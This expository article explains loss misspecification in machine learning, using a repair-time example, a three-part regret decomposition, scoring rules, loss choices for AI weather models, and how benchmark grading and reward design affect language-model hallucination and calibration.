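# Loss misspecification in machine learning: when correct optimisation solves the wrong problem

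## What training optimises and how it can miss the task

In machine learning, a program fits a model to data by adjusting the model to reduce its loss, a numerical measure of its errors, as far as it can. Loss misspecification occurs when this process works as intended but the model still does its job badly, because a low loss did not amount to good performance. Statisticians faced this problem before machine learning existed, whenever they chose a formula for fitting a curve. It now arises in systems from delivery forecasts to chatbots, nearly all of which engineers build by lowering some loss.

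### The parts of a training run

A training run starts with data, usually pairs of an input and its outcome, such as a description of a faulty machine and the number of minutes its repair took. The engineer chooses a model family, which is the set of functions or distributions that training can produce. A family might contain all straight lines, or the far larger set of functions that a neural network can represent with different weights. The engineer also chooses a training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm is built to lower. For numerical outcomes, a common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome.

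Ideally the algorithm would lower the risk, the average of the loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody can compute that average, because most of those cases are not in the data. The algorithm lowers the average over the training sample instead. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, describe the usual way of doing it, gradient descent, which repeats one small correction many times. For a model with a single adjustable number w, one gradient step is

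new w = w − η × (slope of the average loss at w)

where η is a small positive step size. If raising w would raise the loss, the slope is positive and the step lowers w; if raising w would lower the loss, the step raises it. A neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and each step moves all of them together. The formula contains the loss, the data and the current model, and nothing else. Whatever the engineer cares about but left out of those has no effect on where the steps lead.

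The engineer cares about the task loss, which is the loss the user suffers when the model is used, whether or not anyone can write it down. *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction* (2015) uses the term for the loss on which a learner is judged after training. Writing for policymakers in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) similarly distinguish the "ideal specification", a description of what the designer wants, from the "design specification" that goes into the system and the "revealed specification", which is what the system actually does.

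A training objective combines separate decisions about which variable the model predicts, how much an error counts given its size and direction, and how much weight each kind of case gets.

A project can fail because its model predicts the wrong variable, however errors are penalised. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the use of health-care costs as a stand-in for health-care needs. Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to care, so even a perfect forecast of costs would have understated their needs. Amazon's experimental résumé screener had the same kind of fault. Rudner and Toner recount that Amazon trained it on the résumés of past hires, and that it learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

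Data scientists sometimes have practical reasons for choosing such targets. Guerdan, Saxena and Chancellor (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they pick a target variable. Validity was one of five criteria, alongside simplicity, portability, resource requirements and predictability, and interviewees sometimes replaced a candidate target because it was too hard to predict. This is sensible when data are limited, but a low loss may then partly reflect the choice of an easy target. The same concern applies to analyses that language models write. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) studies whether these analyses estimate the outcome needed for a high-stakes decision.

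Penalties differ even between models with nearly the same purpose. The package-delivery model in *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time* (2025) is trained to predict arrival times mainly with squared error, which penalises an hour early as much as an hour late. The delivery-time model in *Learning Optimization Proxies for Sequential Contextual Stochastic Programs* (2026) is trained with a quantile loss, which can penalise errors in one direction more than the other. Training can also weight cases differently, as in a pneumonia-detection experiment in *Misaligned by Design* (2025) that counted errors on one class 99 times as heavily as errors on the rest.

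### A worked example: promising a repair time

Suppose that a repair takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 110 minutes with probability 0.1. The model is a single number m, the time that the firm quotes to every customer, and the training loss is squared error. Assume also that data are unlimited, so that the average over the sample equals the risk:

risk(m) = 0.9 × (m − 10)² + 0.1 × (m − 110)²

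The slope of this curve is 2(m − 20), so with a step size of 0.1, each gradient step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 20. Starting from 0, the quoted time goes to 4, then 7.2, then 9.76, and after twenty steps it is 19.8. It converges to 20, the average repair time, because the average always minimises squared error, even though no repair ever takes 20 minutes.

This doesn't always matter. If a firm wants to budget its technicians' total hours, an estimate of 20 minutes is exactly right. But if the firm has to keep 95% of its promises, promising 20 minutes is no better than promising 10, because it breaks 10% of its promises either way. The shortest promise that meets the rule is 110 minutes.

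Minimising the 95% quantile loss instead gives that answer. This loss adds 0.95 for each minute a repair overruns the promised time and 0.05 for each minute it finishes early. For any promise between 10 and 110 minutes, a tenth of repairs overrun, so promising one more minute lowers the average loss by 0.095 (0.1 × 0.95) for those repairs and raises it by 0.045 (0.9 × 0.05) for the rest. The average loss therefore falls until the promise reaches 110 minutes, after which no repairs overrun and a longer promise only raises it.

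| Promise (minutes) | Average squared error | Average 95% quantile loss | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 20 | 900 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 110 | 9,000 | 4.5 | 0% |

The promise that the firm needs has ten times the squared error of the one that training produced. An engineer who watched only the training loss would think the run had succeeded.

Retailers face a version of this choice when they predict delivery dates. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, used more than five million order records from an industrial partner. Their models forecast a distribution of delivery times for each order, so they could pick different dates from the same forecast. With one of their methods, the median of the distribution gave the exact day for 61.5% of orders and detected 63.2% of late deliveries.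 They then chose a higher quantile using a rule that puts extra weight on errors for late orders. Exact-day accuracy fell to 50.6% and detection of late deliveries rose to 76.7%. They did not retrain the model, so the difference comes entirely from how the rule for picking a date weights errors. Which date is better depends on whether the retailer wants accurate dates or early warnings, which can't be determined from the order records.

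### Splitting the regret into three gaps

The repair example had unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real projects have neither, and a model that does badly might do so for several reasons at once. Some notation separates them. Write T for task risk, the average of the task loss over the population, and name four predictors:

- a is the model that training actually produced;
- b is the member of the family with the lowest training risk;
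- c is the member of the family with the lowest task risk;
- d is the best possible predictor for the task, inside the family or out.

Regret is the shortfall between what a chosen model achieves and the best that was achievable, here T(a) − T(d). Adding and subtracting the middle two predictors gives

T(a) − T(d) = [T(a) − T(b)] + [T(b) − T(c)] + [T(c) − T(d)]

The first bracket is the training gap, which comes from having too little data or from optimising imperfectly. The middle bracket is the loss gap, which comes from minimising the wrong loss. The last is the family gap, which comes from leaving better predictors out of the family. Loss misspecification means that the loss gap is large, so the member of the family with the lowest training risk does markedly worse on the task than another member would. What counts as markedly worse depends on what the user can tolerate.

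The loss gap cannot be negative, because b and c both belong to the family and c has the lowest task risk in it. The family gap cannot be negative either, because d has the lowest task risk of all predictors and c is one of them. The training gap can be negative, because b is chosen for its performance on the training loss rather than on the task. A model that does worse than b on the training loss can therefore have a lower task risk.

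This happens easily in the repair example. Suppose the firm's task loss is the quantile loss, so that T is 9.0 at 20 minutes and 4.5 at 110. If a training sample of twenty repairs includes four long ones, the sample average is 30 minutes and T is 8.5, so the unrepresentative sample has helped the firm and the training gap is −0.5. About a third of samples of twenty contain three or more long repairs, and all of these give a negative gap. Poor optimisation can help too. Gradient descent starting from 200 minutes reaches 112 after three steps, where T is 4.6, and every further step makes the firm worse off until the run settles at 20.

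The training gap can be positive or negative, and it shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. In this example its typical size is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of repairs, or about 0.34 for twenty repairs and 0.015 for ten thousand. The loss gap stays at 4.5 because it compares b with c, which depend on the population, the two losses and the family, but not on the sample or the optimiser. The family gap doesn't depend on the sample or the optimiser either.

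Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They consider a decision-maker who must choose, for instance, how much of a product to order. The decision-maker fits a probability distribution to past data by maximum likelihood, which picks from the chosen family the distribution that makes the data most probable, and then takes the decision that would be cheapest if that distribution were true. Under standard regularity conditions, regret converges to the sum of the loss gap and the family gap as data accumulate. The rest of the regret is the training gap, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Multiplied by that square root, its distribution approaches a bell curve centred on zero. Where that curve has any width, the training gap in a large sample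 is negative about as often as it is positive. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) had already established that regret converges to constants that need not be zero. It also covers a method that uses no family and takes the decision that was cheapest on the sample, and that method's regret does go to zero.

The loss gap and the family gap are not independent. Suppose the firm's booking form has a box for repairs that need a replacement part, and these are exactly the 110-minute repairs. The best possible predictor quotes 110 minutes when the box is ticked and 10 when it is not, and has a task risk of zero. A fully trained model that quotes one number for every repair then has a regret of 9.0, of which 4.5 is loss gap and 4.5 is family gap. If the family is widened to allow one number for each state of the box, minimising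 squared error gives 10 and 110, and both gaps fall to zero with the loss unchanged. If a tick only made a long repair more likely, squared error would give the average within each group, and the loss gap could remain. Squared error, like any other loss, is therefore misspecified only relative to a task, a population and a family.

### Overfitting, optimisation failure and bugs

The standard theory of learning also splits error into three parts, but none of them measures whether the loss is wrong for the task. Bottou and Bousquet divide a model's excess error into approximation error (the family is too small), estimation error (the sample is too small) and optimisation error (the algorithm stopped short of the minimum). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of current theory around the same three sources. Both measure every part with a single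 loss. If that loss is also the task loss, b and c are the same model, the loss gap is zero, and the training gap cannot be negative. If the two losses differ, all three errors can be zero while the model does badly at the task. In the repair example without the booking form, 20 minutes has none of the three errors, and the firm still breaks one promise in ten.

Overfitting is part of the training gap. A model that memorised the duration of every past repair by its ticket number would have zero loss on the training sample and a high loss on the next ticket. More data or a less flexible model family would help. When the loss itself is wrong, its average can be just as low on new cases as on old ones, because the model has correctly learned to minimise a loss that doesn't match the task.

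An optimisation failure is also part of the training gap, but it shows up on the training sample, where other parameter values for the same model would give a lower loss. The natural response is to run the optimiser for longer or replace it. When the loss is wrong, this can make the model worse at the task, as it did in the run that started from 200 minutes.

A bug is a mismatch between a program and its specification, such as a flipped sign or a mislabelled column. It makes the program minimise something other than the stated loss, and correcting the code fixes the problem. In loss misspecification, the code implements the stated loss correctly, but the loss itself is wrong for the task. The distinction is less clear when the mistake is in the data. If the repair log recorded when technicians arrived but not when they finished, one engineer might call that a bug and another a badly chosen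 variable.

Statisticians have had a name for the broader mistake since the 1950s. Hypothesis testing recognises two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed effect, and Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added another: giving "the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer with nineteen particle diameters asked a statistician how to estimate their average and spread, given that the experimental method could not detect particles below a certain size. The statistician handed over a paper on exactly that problem. But the engineer had not measured the diameters. The particles had settled in a liquid, and the time elapsed fixed each diameter in advance, while the percentage of particles larger than it varied at random. The recommended method was sound but meant for a different kind of data. The mistake came to light only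 because one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the printed table. Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication between the person with the problem and the person with the method. Kimball's definition set aside, half in jest, the case where a wrong answer to the wrong problem turns out to be right for the real one, which is what a negative training gap can amount to.

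## What a loss function asks a model to predict

In the repair example, the same data and model family led to a quoted time of 20 minutes under squared error and 110 minutes under the 95% quantile loss, because the two losses have different ideal predictions. The ideal prediction for any loss is the one with the lowest average loss when the probability of each outcome is known exactly. An engineer who works it out before training knows what a successful run will produce and can check whether that is what the user needs.

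### The ideal answer under each loss

Suppose that an outcome Y varies at random around a mean of μ, and that the model must predict it with a single number m. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (m − Y)² = (m − μ)² + variance of Y

The prediction m has no effect on the variance, so the average squared error is lowest when m equals the mean, μ. Similarly, a model with inputs trained under squared error learns the average outcome among cases with the same inputs.

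The median minimises average absolute error. Raising the prediction m by a tiny amount increases the error by that amount for every outcome below m and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, so the average error falls until half of the outcomes lie below m. The quantile loss multiplies the error by τ when the outcome is above m and by 1 − τ when it is below, as with the weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in the repair example. The average loss is then lowest when a share τ of the outcomes lies below m. Setting τ to 0.5 gives the median again.

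When the outcome is a category, the simplest loss is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average is one minus the probability of the chosen class, so the best answer is always the most likely class. If a classifier gives a scan a 51% chance of being healthy and a 49% chance of showing disease, it should answer "healthy" under this loss. This is a poor rule when missing a disease is much worse than raising a false alarm, which is one reason engineers sometimes weight the classes differently.

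People who ask for a forecast often don't say which of these answers they want. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how serious this problem can be by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knows the process forecasts the true mean for each day. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. The last row of the table shows a forecaster who also knows the process and learns in advance which loss will apply.

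| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by outcome | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Told the loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error because the asset's distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. The pessimist also wins easily when the error is divided by the outcome, because a forecast below the outcome can never miss by more than 100% of it, while a forecast above the outcome can miss by a huge multiple of it when the outcome is tiny. The pessimist's forecast of 0.05 is still far too high on some days, but it overshoots by less than the other two. The forecaster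 who knows the loss uses the same knowledge of the asset to give four different forecasts: the mean, 0.455 times the mean, a number barely above zero, and 2.366 times the mean.

Gneiting concluded that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the loss or name the summary they want, and that if they name a summary, they should score the forecast with a loss whose ideal answer is that summary. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents judged forecasts by percentage error. A firm that picks its demand forecasts this way will tend to pick ones that are too low.

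Statisticians call a summary of a distribution elicitable if some loss has its lowest average at that summary and nowhere else. According to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), means and quantiles are elicitable in general, but the variance is not. The mode of a continuous quantity is not elicitable either, although 0-1 loss does pick out the likeliest of a fixed list of classes. Expected shortfall, a popular measure of financial risk, is the average financial loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and it is also not elicitable.

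No loss on a single predicted number can have the variance as its ideal answer, as a test that Gneiting credits to Osband shows. If a loss has its lowest average at the same value under two distributions, it also has its lowest average at that value under any mixture of them, because the average loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the separate ones. A quantity that is always 0 and another that is always 10 both have a variance of zero, so a loss for the variance would also have its lowest average at zero for a coin flip between them, but that coin flip has a variance of 25. A model can still learn the variance indirectly, by predicting the mean of Y and the mean of Y² and calculating it from those.

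Many losses share the same ideal answer, so knowing that answer does not fully determine which loss to use. For any convex function φ, the loss φ(y) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(y − m) has the mean as an ideal answer, and squared error is the case where φ(x) = x². Any of these losses would serve a perfect forecaster equally well, but the choice matters for imperfect ones. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* cites a result by Patton that switching between such losses can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts, even with unlimited data.

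### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can avoid choosing a summary by giving a probability for every possible outcome. Users, such as the retailers choosing delivery dates, can then take whichever summary suits them. Evaluating such a forecast requires a loss defined on probabilities, called a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected value.

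The most common one in machine learning is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, then

average log loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. With more than two outcomes, the extra loss from reporting the wrong probabilities is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

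The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is proper because predicting the mean minimises expected squared error, and the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1. Absolute error is not proper, because predicting the median minimises its expected value. When rain has a 70% chance, the median outcome is 1, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting a 100% chance of rain.

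### Why AI weather forecasts came out blurred

The first AI weather models to rival conventional forecasting, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), learned mainly by minimising squared error. They were very accurate by the usual measures, but their weather maps were unrealistically smooth and their storms too weak. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) traced both problems to the squared-error loss.

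Take a single quantity, such as the wind at one place, scaled so that it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, which is limited by how predictable the weather is. It also has an amplitude s, the standard deviation of the forecast itself. The average squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ = (s − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²

which is lowest when s equals ρ. Suppose that ρ is 0.6. A forecast with a realistic amplitude of 1 has an average squared error of 0.80. Multiplying every value of that forecast by 0.6 lowers the error to 0.64, although this adds no information about the weather. If ρ is below 0.5, the realistic forecast does worse than a forecast of zero every day, which has an error of 1.

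Meteorologists call the spatial version of this problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place has one error where the storm occurs and another where it was forecast. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 units in one of five neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely. Forecasting the full storm in one cell gives a total squared error of 200 whenever the guess is wrong, or 160 on average. Forecasting no storm gives 100. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 2 units in every cell, the average increase in each, which gives 80 even though a 2-unit increase across all five cells cannot happen.

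Small features are affected most, because a given error in position is larger relative to their size. Predicting a wave-like pattern a sixth of a wavelength out of place gives a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and the same squared error as leaving the pattern out. That distance is 33 km for a pattern with a wavelength of 200 km and 1,000 km for one with a wavelength of 6,000 km.

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates. As expected, all seven models trained on squared error lost fine detail as the forecasts went further ahead. By day 5 they had less than half the real energy at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 at about 1,300 km. The other three models, trained on different losses, kept their fine detail, though one, Atlas, had too much. The seven had quite different network designs, so design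 is unlikely to explain the missing detail. But the models also differed in their data and training schedules, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

Subich and colleagues could isolate it, because they changed the loss while keeping the model and data the same. Their starting point was another way of writing the squared error:

s² + 1 − 2sρ = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ)

The first term on the right is the error in amplitude. The second reflects the imperfect correlation, but because it is multiplied by s, a model can reduce it by muting the forecast. The modified loss removes this option:

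(s − 1)² + 2 × (the larger of s² and 1) × (1 − ρ)

For amplitudes up to 1, the second term is now constant, so the loss is lowest at the realistic amplitude. With ρ at 0.6, the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the muted one scores 0.96. The full version splits each weather map into patterns of different sizes and applies the formula to each size separately, so that a model can't make up for missing small-scale variation with too much variation at larger scales.

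They fine-tuned GraphCast on this loss for about 26 GPU-days and tested it on the weather of 2022. They put the original model's effective resolution at 1,250 km, the wavelength at which its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real energy, and the fine-tuned model's at about 160 km. The improvement is large, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the fine-tuned model did not lose energy at small scales in the same way. For that model, they used the wavelength at which its longer forecasts began to show too much variation. A control model fine-tuned on the same schedule with ordinary squared error stayed blurred, which rules out extra training as the cause of the improvement.

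The change mattered most for violent weather. Five days before Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, both versions predicted its position to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the original model increasingly underestimated storms' strength at longer range, while the fine-tuned model's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analyses it learned from. Both models predicted the storms' positions equally well. Rainfall forecasts got worse at short range. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being patchy and never negative, which doesn't fit the assumptions behind the formula.

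### Training weather models on a probabilistic score

A single sharp forecast gives no indication of how uncertain it is. Forecasters therefore run ensembles, sets of forecasts whose disagreement indicates the uncertainty, and developers now often train models to produce them directly. A common loss for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical quantities. For an ensemble of forecasts and one observed outcome,

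CRPS = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of forecasts)

The first term is lower when the forecasts are accurate, and the subtracted term lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. CRPS reduces to absolute error for a single forecast (*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, 2026).

Suppose the outcome will be either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A large ensemble in which every forecast is 5 has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) of 5. An ensemble split evenly between 0 and 10 also misses by 5 on average, but its forecasts differ from each other by 5 on average, and CRPS subtracts half of that difference, which gives 2.5. CRPS therefore rewards a model for producing forecasts that could come true. If the loss were the squared error of each forecast taken alone,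 the split ensemble would score 50 and the ensemble of 5s would score 25.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues trained a model this way at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). Each forecast in the ensemble starts from different random noise, which the model learns to turn into plausible differences in the weather. They used only two or four forecasts at a time in training, and corrected the formula for such small numbers. Individual forecasts still had realistic detail ten days ahead, whereas those from ECMWF's model trained on squared error had blurred. The new model also outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and time ranges.

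CRPS also supports a more cautious reading of the GraphCast experiment. Subich and colleagues built ensembles from nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. The modified loss increased the spread within these ensembles, bringing it closer to the size of the actual errors. It also improved CRPS from 84.3 to 80.5 for five-day forecasts of one standard measure of atmospheric pressure patterns. But further training on ordinary squared error improved CRPS to 82.1, and training on absolute error improved it to 80.6. Over half of the gain on this measure therefore came from something other than the penalty on muted forecasts, even though only the modified loss restored the finest detail.

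*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) reports that by 2026 developers had trained several leading global models on CRPS, including FGN and FourCastNet 3, and had extended the method to regional forecasting. Choi and Hong (2026) describe a recent example, Astra, in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*. They trained it in two stages, using a form of CRPS in the second. Astra had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 560 of 570 combinations of variable and time range. It was about as good as GenCast, which generates forecasts by gradually removing noise, and needed a tenth of the training compute. CRPS is therefore a strong choice, but other losses can also produce sharp and accurate ensembles.

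*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) explains that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), in its usual form, depends only on the distribution of forecasts at each location. Suppose that two neighbouring towns are always both wet or both dry. An ensemble that makes each town wet in half its members, independently of the other, gets the same CRPS as one that makes both towns wet in the same half. The independent ensemble would seriously mislead someone planning for floods along a whole river.

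Researchers are addressing this by scoring patterns as well as points. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield compared models trained on ordinary CRPS with models trained on scores for whole maps or neighbourhoods. Forecast skill was broadly similar, and every loss that accounted for spatial scale made the forecasts more realistic. They describe the study as preliminary, and its skill comparison used a coarse grid of about one degree. Choi and Hong added a comparison of features that combine several variables and neighbouring locations. In a smaller version of Astra, this lowered CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time. In the local-weather model of *Vernier* (2026), an added loss on spatial patterns suppressed false detail, such as the outlines of fields appearing in the wind forecasts, but made those forecasts slightly less accurate.

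Defenders of squared error can reply that a blurred forecast is right for some users. If a power company's costs grow with the square of the error in its wind forecast, the blurred forecast costs it the least. Experiments support this reply. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, trained versions of one UK weather model on squared error and on a loss that preserves local detail. The squared-error version generally matched observations slightly better point by point, while the sharper version generally did better on scores that give credit for near misses, most clearly for wind.

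The reply shows that squared error is the right loss for those users, but not that it is a good default for a public weather service, whose users also include people deciding whether to evacuate. An ensemble can serve both groups, because the power company can use the average of the forecasts and an emergency planner can look at the storms in individual forecasts. In Choi and Hong's tests, the average of Astra's ensemble had a lower squared error than the single forecasts of GraphCast and two other earlier models. Those models differ in more than their loss, but the results give no sign that users who want the average get worse forecasts when a model learns the whole distribution. The main drawback is the extra computing, since an ensemble requires many forecasts instead of one.

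### Marking language models right or wrong

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why these errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and another for why they persist through later training.

Pretraining uses log loss, which is proper, so a model minimises it by matching how often things appear in the text. If the text gives many people's birthdays, all correct, but leaves out one person's, the model can do no better for that person than spread its probability over the whole year, and any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Shifting probability to "I don't know" would make this error less likely but raise the log loss, because such text usually gives a date there.

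To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a quiz in which half of the statements are valid, half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities decide which is which. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − two corrections

One correction is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is below 1% for birthdays. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. It should be small after training on log loss, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the model's error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates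 how many don't appear at all, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

In this idealised case, the errors belong to the training gap rather than the loss gap. With unlimited error-free text and a model family large enough to match it, the model with the lowest log loss would state no falsehoods. Real text contains mistakes, and a model lowers its log loss by reproducing them, so more data of the same kind would not remove those errors. The argument does not imply that finished products must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know".

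Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that every computable model must hallucinate. Their central proof takes any list of models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. The proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. Another proof, about a problem that no computer program can always solve, allows the model only two answers, neither of which is to abstain. These arguments show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods when it is free to decline.

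The explanation for persistent hallucinations concerns grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". This is 0-1 loss with abstention counted as an error, so the best strategy is always to give the most likely answer, even when it is probably wrong. A model that is 30% confident earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine marked answers right or wrong with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

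"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving each question a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. The expected score from answering with confidence c is then c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so guessing with 30% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average.

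| Model's confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties like these have a long history in human exams, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in mainstream benchmarks rather than in new tests for hallucination, because a model that abstains sensibly would do well on a special test but still fall behind on all the others.

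The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish the full claim. Unlike a training loss, a benchmark affects a model only if developers train with similar scoring or use its scores to choose between models. Both are plausible, but the survey of benchmarks does not measure how much either contributes to hallucination.

Right-or-wrong marking, like squared error, suits some users. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests loses little when a model guesses at a fix, because the tests will reject a bad one, but a wrong guess about a dose may seriously harm a patient. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done in each application, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark and propose stating the threshold openly as a compromise. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, since an answer can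 contain several errors of different sizes, or express doubt by leaving out a detail.

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers do train models on right-or-wrong marks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence q, and changed the reward to

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score, so for any given answer the model does best by reporting its true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Log loss would not work here, even though it is proper. With natural logarithms, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. A model could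 therefore gain by being wrong on purpose.

This reward is closely related to the exam with penalties. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Averaged over thresholds, a right answer earns 2q − q² points and a wrong one earns −q², which are exactly the rewards in the formula of Damani and colleagues. Stating a confidence honestly is therefore equivalent to deciding well whether to answer at every threshold.

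In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the necessary evidence removed from some questions, the reward produced 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other question sets, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and accuracy was slightly higher.

The same results give mixed support to the idea that right-or-wrong rewards make models overconfident. Before this training, the gap was 0.53 on the main questions and 0.40 on the unfamiliar ones. The ordinary reward narrowed the gap on the main questions, which were used for training and where accuracy had risen sharply, but widened it on the unfamiliar ones. The gap can also be reduced without changing the reward. A separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers reduced it to 0.07 on the main questions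 and 0.24 on the unfamiliar ones, though this requires training and running two models. Even with the new reward, the gap on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, so a user who wants only answers above 75% confidence could not safely rely on the model's stated confidence.

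## When the model family leaves out the right answer

Log loss is lowest when a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, but this is possible only if the model family contains the true distribution, and often it doesn't. Engineers fit straight lines to curved relationships because lines are simple and need little data, and even a large language model may be too small to represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. Training then produces a wrong member of the family, and which one depends on the loss and on where the data came from. Neither would make a lasting difference if the family contained the true distribution.

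### The closest member

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising log loss on the sample. A model's average log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the model gives it. With enough data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from the truth. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this derivation and cite the econometrician Halbert White for the exact conditions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White showed that the estimate converges even when the family leaves out the true distribution, but that the limit may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. The result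 also covers direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to people's choices between answers by maximum likelihood.

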